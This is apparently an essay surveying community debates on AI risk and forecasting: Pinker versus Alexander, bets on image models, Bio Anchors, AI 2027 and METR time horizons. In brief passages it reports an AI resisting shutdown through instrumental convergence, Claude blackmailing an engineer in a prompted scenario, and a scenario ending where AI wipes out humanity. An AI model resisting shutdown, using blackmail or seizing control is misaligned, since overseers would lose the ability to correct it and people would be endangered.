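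Meadows answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing itself an enormous number of times. Each game ended in a clear win or loss, and feedback is rarely that clear in life. AI agents could do hour-long software tasks but still struggled to order a burrito. He also quoted Ben Chugg, a podcast host who works in machine learning. Chugg granted that some neural network can approximate any function, including whatever the brain does, but said nothing follows from this about the networks people actually build.

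Chugg is correct, but thomas_mk was making a different argument, about what training selects for, which doesn't depend on a suitable network existing in theory. Meadows's doubts were reasonable in 2025, when agents did noticeably worse on messier tasks. The events at OpenAI a year later support his critics, because agents that coordinate and acquire resources over long periods are doing much of what he thought language models could not do.

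Two other members, Missing_Minus and lil-swampy-kitty, explained why an agent could try to survive without a survival instinct. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will work out that it can make more if it stays switched on. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as survival. Meadows agreed with the logic but said it didn't apply to language models. He wrote that Claude "happily dies billions of times a day", and that it had blackmailed the engineer because researchers prompted it to play a part. He admitted that his theory of what makes something an agent was only a strong hunch. Because he accepted the logic, he would have no objection left if language models did become agents.

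The objection about speed moved Meadows most. He had compared a dangerous AGI to serial killers and dictators, whom the world already has to deal with. Jacob, a reader on Substack, replied that human killers think slowly and can be imprisoned. Meadows said he had no convincing proof that AGI would be any less dangerous than Jacob suggested. Chugg's co-host, Vaden, suggested that experiments take time no matter how fast you think. Meadows was unconvinced, because he thought an AGI that had read every book could do a huge amount of useful thinking before it needed another experiment.

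The critics made the stronger arguments in all three exchanges, though Meadows deserves credit for publishing the objections and changing his mind in public. He maintained that he still differed from the doomers in important ways. But after he conceded that a fast-thinking AGI might be very dangerous, his remaining disagreement with them was mostly about how long it would take to build one.

### The quarrel with Pinker

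In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation post set off a panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's proposal to debate, saying that debates reward zingers and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but still called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip machine. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that finding the truth had never been his reason for proposing the debate. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable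 and wanted to read it back to him on a stage.

Their main disagreement was about what intelligence is. In the passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, and an all-knowing superintelligence. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so cleverness alone won't achieve much.

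Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point models will pass humans. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just below human level. He also reviewed Pinker's record of doubting each generation of models. In 2022, as Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Pinker had been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

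Alexander then turned to psychology, Pinker's own field. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. They call the common factor *g*, and Pinker has defended it in his writing. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and across animal species. AI models show a similar pattern too. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in the last two.

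This is a strong reply, but it depends less on *g* than Alexander suggests. *g* describes how abilities vary together but doesn't show how far they can go. AI abilities may vary together because newer models have more data and computing power, which would raise every score at once even if the skills had nothing else in common. That hardly matters for Alexander's purposes as long as companies can keep adding both. It matters more if good training data run out at the top of the human range, which he had listed in June as a reason progress might slow there.

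Pinker's argument about experiments is stronger, and Vaden raised the same obstacle with Meadows. Alexander had already given it some weight in *My AI Opinions*, where he noted that new technology requires a lot of tinkering and left a 25% chance that it would take at least 50 years to get from AGI to an AI that can produce a century of progress in one year. But to be dangerous, an AI only needs enough of an advantage over the people trying to stop it, not the complete knowledge it has in Pinker's caricature.

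*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Alexander clearly won the argument about direction. The likelihood of catastrophe depends much more on speed and scale, and on the AI's goals. When Aaronson's account of the 2022 debate appeared on the Alignment Forum, commenters complained that Pinker seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. He had mocked the idea of a machine developing "an alpha-male lust for domination", but the paperclip machine would resist being switched off without any such lust.

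Pinker replied on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It puts Alexander's probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, which turns two estimates made three years apart into a range. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points." Alexander's admission that he may be attached to 20% partly supports this. But anyone deciding whether to regulate AI has to judge whether the danger is large or negligible, and Pinker's "preposterous" is also an estimate, though not a numerical one.

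### Whose opinions the threads show

These comments shouldn't be treated as a poll of the community, as Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2025* shows. The blog's comment section seemed to him full of people demanding harsher punishment for criminals. But of the 5,975 readers who took the survey, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times.

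Comments on AI probably also mislead because people are more likely to reply to posts they disagree with. Meadows argued against doom and heard mostly from people who were worried about it, while Alexander, who argued for taking doom seriously, heard from people who thought nanobots were nonsense. Someone who read only one of these discussions could get the wrong idea of what most readers think. Alexander's write-up of the 2025 survey covers Trump, long COVID, architecture and crime, but not AI. About 5,500 respondents let him publish their answers for anyone to download.

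## Bets and forecasts about AI progress

Readers of Scott Alexander's blogs often answer a confident claim about AI by asking for odds. Someone who says that something will "probably" happen can later claim to have meant almost anything. A bet requires both sides to agree on a date, a test and a judge, and the odds they accept show how sure they are.

The result of a bet shows what happened but not why, and one result isn't enough to judge whether 60% or 95% was the better forecast. Some disagreements are also hard to bet on. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, and mass unemployment poses a milder version of the same problem. One commenter offered to bet $1,000 that AI wouldn't take everyone's jobs, then noted that the money might be nearly worthless if it did.

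### Pictures of a fox in lipstick

In June 2022 Alexander was arguing with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, about whether language models would stop making silly mistakes as they grew. Two years earlier, when GPT-2 failed to add 2 and 1, Marcus had concluded that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". Alexander predicted in his post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* that making the models larger would fix such mistakes.

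The same argument soon extended to image generation. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix such errors. Vitor, a commenter, thought fixing them would take a real internal model of the world, which would make the problem about as hard as human-level AI, and offered to bet.

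They staked $100. On 1 June 2025, the best image model of the day, chosen by Alexander, would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
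- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known in the community, would settle any disagreement.

These terms were lenient, since Alexander could win the bet even if a model got most of its pictures wrong. A model that gets each scene right in one picture out of fifteen has an even chance of succeeding within ten tries, and therefore an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts.

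Three months later, Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate pictures of people, so he replaced the people in his prompts with robots. He judged that it had succeeded on three of the five prompts, one of them because he accepted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Commenters objected so strongly that Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to label data for AI developers, asked his staff to judge the pictures. They passed only the picture of the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

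| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Users of prediction markets had put the chance that Alexander would win his image generation bet by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious when Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, ruled that he had not. The models had still not drawn a llama with a bell on its tail. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, ChatGPT 4o had got all five scenes right on the first attempt by June 2025, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

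So Vitor was wrong about how hard the problem was, but Alexander's forecast of "a few months" was also wrong. Leaving aside the claim he withdrew, the first model he thought good enough came more than two years later. He won the bet only because it had a three-year deadline.

The result didn't settle the argument with Marcus, who asked in the blog's comments which of his claims had failed. He said his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not fix hallucinations (confident false statements) or bad reasoning, and that this still seemed true. Another commenter replied that models now handled all his old GPT-2 examples. Both can be right, because companies had done more than add data. From 2024, they also let models reason for much longer before answering. The bet was on whether a model would draw the pictures by a certain date, using any method.

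Alexander concluded more broadly that "real understanding" is just pattern-matching on deeper patterns. But 4o still got a harder prompt wrong, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder that had a key in its mouth. He compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison.

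### Bio Anchors

Forecasting AGI is much harder than forecasting one skill. The best-known attempt of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, then projected when developers could afford that much.

Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many AGI would take, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The highest, 10⁴⁵, covered all the calculations done by animal brains over evolutionary history, but counted only nematode worms because other animals added a negligible amount. She then projected how much companies would spend, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the number of FLOPs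 needed. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and thought she had been right about most of the difficult things. Progress came largely from computing power, and she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. The biological guesses mattered surprisingly little, because the highest and lowest cancelled out.

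Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. John Crox, who checked the forecasts in 2025 against data from the research group Epoch, found that effective computing power had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Small differences in growth rates add up over such a distance. Alexander puts the gap that AI had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growing 3.6-fold a year, that takes about 22 years. Growing 10.7-fold, it takes less than 12. If you correct only the figure for algorithms, it takes 13, so that one number accounts for most of the error. (Cotra's model was more complicated than this sum.)

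Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that progress towards a harder goal would be slower. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more easy improvements remain, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

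Alexander credits some of Cotra's early critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned the algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values, and that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. None has appeared, but he was probably right that AGI would come before 2050.

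A single bad number may not fully explain the forecast's error. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, and a reader in the comment thread *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* noted that she listed about five changes, none of them simply faster algorithms. This suggests the model had enough adjustable parts to produce a range of dates. Alexander is also pleased that a later version of the model, using the new figures, predicts AGI in 2030, which matches current opinion. That agreement is weak evidence for 2030, because current opinion rests on the same recent trends.

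### AI 2027

Bio Anchors gave a distribution of dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story instead, published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a fairly accurate scenario in 2021. Alexander's job was to make the new one readable. The main steps are:

- Mid-2025: AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many tasks, while coding agents start to change programmers' work.
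- Late 2025: a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds enormous data centres and trains a model that is especially good at AI research.
- March 2027: AI becomes a superhuman coder.
- The rest of 2027: AI does more and more of the research, and improves itself to superintelligence.

The story then splits into two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which they slow down and people stay in control. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because it could come a little sooner or much later. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as in the story.

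Many of the blog's commenters thought hallucinations would stop AI progress. One had been watching Anthropic's Claude play Pokémon. It would wrongly conclude that a path didn't exist and then try the same useless route again and again. One of the authors answered that each new model hallucinates less, and that AI only needs to become good enough to do AI research, because it can then solve the remaining problems faster than people expect.

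That answer depends entirely on AI research speeding up. Other commenters doubted that it would, because the easy discoveries may run out and because some work can't be sped up by adding more workers. Experiments take time, as Steven Pinker later argued too, and that is a more serious obstacle than hallucinations. In AI research, the bottleneck is computing power. Kokotajlo argues that a shortage of it won't slow progress, but Alexander wrote in *My AI Opinions* that he couldn't entirely follow the argument.

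AI progress soon fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, reported GPT-5's results on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Another user pointed out that the AI 2027 curve reached four hours at 80% by the end of 2025.

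In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that benchmarks and revenue are easy to grade, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

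During 2026 they again brought forward their forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By August he had moved it to November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

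The latest revision is the sharpest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, a level reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

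That is a lot to infer from one report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR would not be surprised by a true speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If the speedup is 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. One version of the forecasters' calculation assumes that AI was already contributing that much in May, so little may have changed since then.

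METR's next report is a better check, since it covers models that the public can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the models' abilities are still improving exponentially. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success, which was 25 minutes in August 2025, would have grown to four hours by about September 2026. The AI 2027 curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, so on this very rough comparison actual progress is most of a year behind it.

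The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying how METR estimates human working times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

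METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. The models did worse on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. This matters for AI 2027 because the step after coding in its scenario is choosing what to research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further by comparing the charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap may come from his method, since he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from another index rather than using a METR measurement. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But even a gap a tenth as large would mean that benchmarks overstate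 how well AI does messy work.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and its boldest predictions are for next year. It has still held up better than its critics expected in August 2025, when it looked as if progress might keep falling further behind the forecast.

### Alexander's dates and a bet he was offered

Alexander forecasts slower progress in *My AI Opinions* than in the story he helped write. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main evidence for early dates is METR's trend. AGI could come later if training data or computing power runs short, or if AI's other flaws are now hiding some way in which it is unsuited to real jobs.

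He separately estimates how long adoption will take, from when AI could do 90% of these jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces, but AI has so far spread faster and could do much of the work of installing itself. He expects delay mainly because of regulation.

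One commenter thought that anyone who really believed in a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 should bet on it. Alexander would lose $1,000 if employment in knowledge work held up and gain $3,000 if it collapsed. At 25% those stakes break even:

0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $0

But the 25% is Alexander's probability that AI will be *able* to do the work. For a collapse in employment, employers also have to adopt it. Multiplying his 25% for AGI by 2027 by his 25% for adoption within three years gives 6.25%, or one in sixteen, that AI is doing half of knowledge work by 2030 by that route. At that probability the bet is a bad one:

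0.0625 × $3,000 − 0.9375 × $1,000 = −$750

He would need to win $15,000 for each $1,000 he risked, and more if the bet ended in 2027. The multiplication isn't exact, because AGI in 2028 followed by even quicker adoption would add a little, and AGI that comes early may also spread fast.

The commenter didn't insist on 2027, but argued that if half of these jobs are going to disappear within ten years, employment should start to fall soon after AGI arrives. That is reasonable, though most of the losses could come near the end of that period. Alexander replied that he wasn't sure employment would collapse at all. He said AI already wrote over 90% of code, yet the market for programmers had barely changed. The commenter complained, correctly, that a forecast in which jobs change but don't disappear is much harder to falsify. A fairer bet would test capability directly, perhaps by having judges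 blindly compare AI and human work in a random sample of jobs.

Another commenter offered to bet $1,000 against Alexander's $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027. Alexander preferred these odds, since he would break even on average if the chance of such replacement were only about one in a thousand. But the commenter first wanted to agree on what "knowledge work" and "replace" meant.

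Alexander's 25% may also be out of date. In June he said he mostly deferred to the AI 2027 team's current forecasts and sided with Lifland's later dates. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate *all* white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a stricter test than his. If he still defers to them, his number should go up. Even at 65%, the chance of both that capability and rapid adoption would be only about 16%, so he should still refuse the $3,000.

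### Machines that forecast

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. A team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

It is less clear how well AI answers conditional questions, such as what a Democratic victory would do to the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these. Causal questions are harder still, because a bad economy might cause the Democratic victory. The institute is testing AI on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

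Alexander most wants forecasts about AI, because people in AI safety would use them to decide on policy and grants. He funds AI safety projects himself through ACX Grants, which he started in 2021 with his own and other donors' money. The programme also gave early funding to Manifold, a site where anyone can open a prediction market.

Good forecasters do unusually badly on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and AI solved one in that time. Some experts doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI, and one miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

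Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected too little. These errors aren't independent, because one year of fast progress can make many forecasts too low at once. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.
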